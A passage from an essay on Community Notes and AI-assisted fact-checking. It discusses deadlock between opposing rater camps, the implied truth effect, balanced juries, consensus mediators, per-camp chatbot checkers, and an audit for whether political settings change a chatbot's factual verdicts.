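The distinction between actual and predicted votes matters most for Supernotes. De and colleagues describe posting a Supernote as soon as its score is high enough. If that score came from predicted votes, raters would influence the verdict only through their past behaviour, and the company could change the prediction model without asking them. The model picked the highest-rated note on a post 70 percent of the time, but only 49 percent when the post had four or more notes.

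### When the two sides can't agree

Systems that give power to people with opposing views often require them to agree, so these systems give no verdict on the most divisive claims. For this reason, Community Notes left a false rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral count uncorrected.

The silence may also favour the camp that is less willing to accept corrections. Suppose one camp would approve 60 percent of the accurate corrections to its own posts and the other only 30 percent, while both readily approve corrections to their opponents' posts. If both camps must approve each correction, 40 percent of the first camp's falsehoods will go uncorrected, and 70 percent of the second's.

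The main defence of showing no note when camps disagree is that the legitimacy of Community Notes depends on it. On this view, people accept the programme because no camp can impose a note on another. Li and colleagues want to avoid turning it into a new version of top-down fact-checking, which many people don't trust. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70 percent of Republicans, and half of all Americans, said fact-checkers were biased.

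However, Martel and colleagues' results suggest that legitimacy may not require withholding verdicts so often. Participants rated a large, balanced and qualified jury about as highly as experts, even when they imagined that it had decided against them. The survey didn't include a jury that failed to reach a decision, so it doesn't show whether people would find that outcome more acceptable.

Saying nothing about a claim can also influence what people believe. Allen and colleagues warn of an "implied truth effect", in which people take the lack of a warning as a sign that someone has verified the claim. Silence is reasonable when the dispute is about values or when nobody has established the fact, but it is much harder to defend when officials have published the answer.

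When raters are deadlocked over a factual note, it could go to a randomly chosen, balanced jury that could see the evidence. Organised groups would find it hard to get their members onto such a jury. The jury would need time, though, so this would help more with rumours that last for weeks than with a video that spreads in an hour. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), Martel suggests that AI systems could similarly pass breaking news and claims they can't easily verify to human fact-checkers.

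Platforms could also show the disagreement. Pol.is, an online consultation tool, groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements and maps where the groups differ (*Habermolt*, 2026). A mediator like the Habermas Machine could describe both what a group agrees on and what still divides it. This would partly answer Volpe's objection, cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), that a system built to produce consensus may conflict with deliberation itself.

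But if a label showed only that raters were divided, any group could make a settled fact look doubtful by voting against it. The label would have to show the evidence separately from the votes. For the Los Angeles rumour, it could state that the Associated Press and state officials had disputed the allegation, link to their explanations, and add that raters disagreed about showing a note.

### A checker for each camp

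Giving each camp its own fact-checker would avoid deadlock, but people might then stop sharing the same facts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism, so a product that adapts to its user's values could lead to separate fact-checkers without anyone planning it. In one experiment, most participants chose a chatbot that shared their politics.

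Li and colleagues imagine a future in which personal AI agents write most of what people read and fit it to each reader's existing beliefs. They argue that Community Notes could then provide a shared reference, because everyone would see the same notes. Several of them work on Community Notes, but their argument is good. However, notes are often missing on the subjects where personal agents would differ most.

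Separate checkers have some advantages. A person who ignores a shared fact-checker might accept a correction from one with familiar values, and rival checkers can expose each other's mistakes. Checkers with a political slant can also be mostly accurate, as both the left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots in that experiment were.

The danger is that a user's politics will determine the verdict as well as the explanation. Sorensen and colleagues point out that someone has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt, and that broad perspectives can become stereotypes of the people who hold them. A developer could let users choose the language, the emphasis and the values behind an argument while keeping verdicts on settled facts the same for everyone.

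Auditors could test whether a chatbot's political settings change its factual verdicts by asking it about several hundred settled claims under every setting it offers. Any verdict that changed from true to false between settings would count as a failure, regardless of which fact-checkers the auditors trusted.
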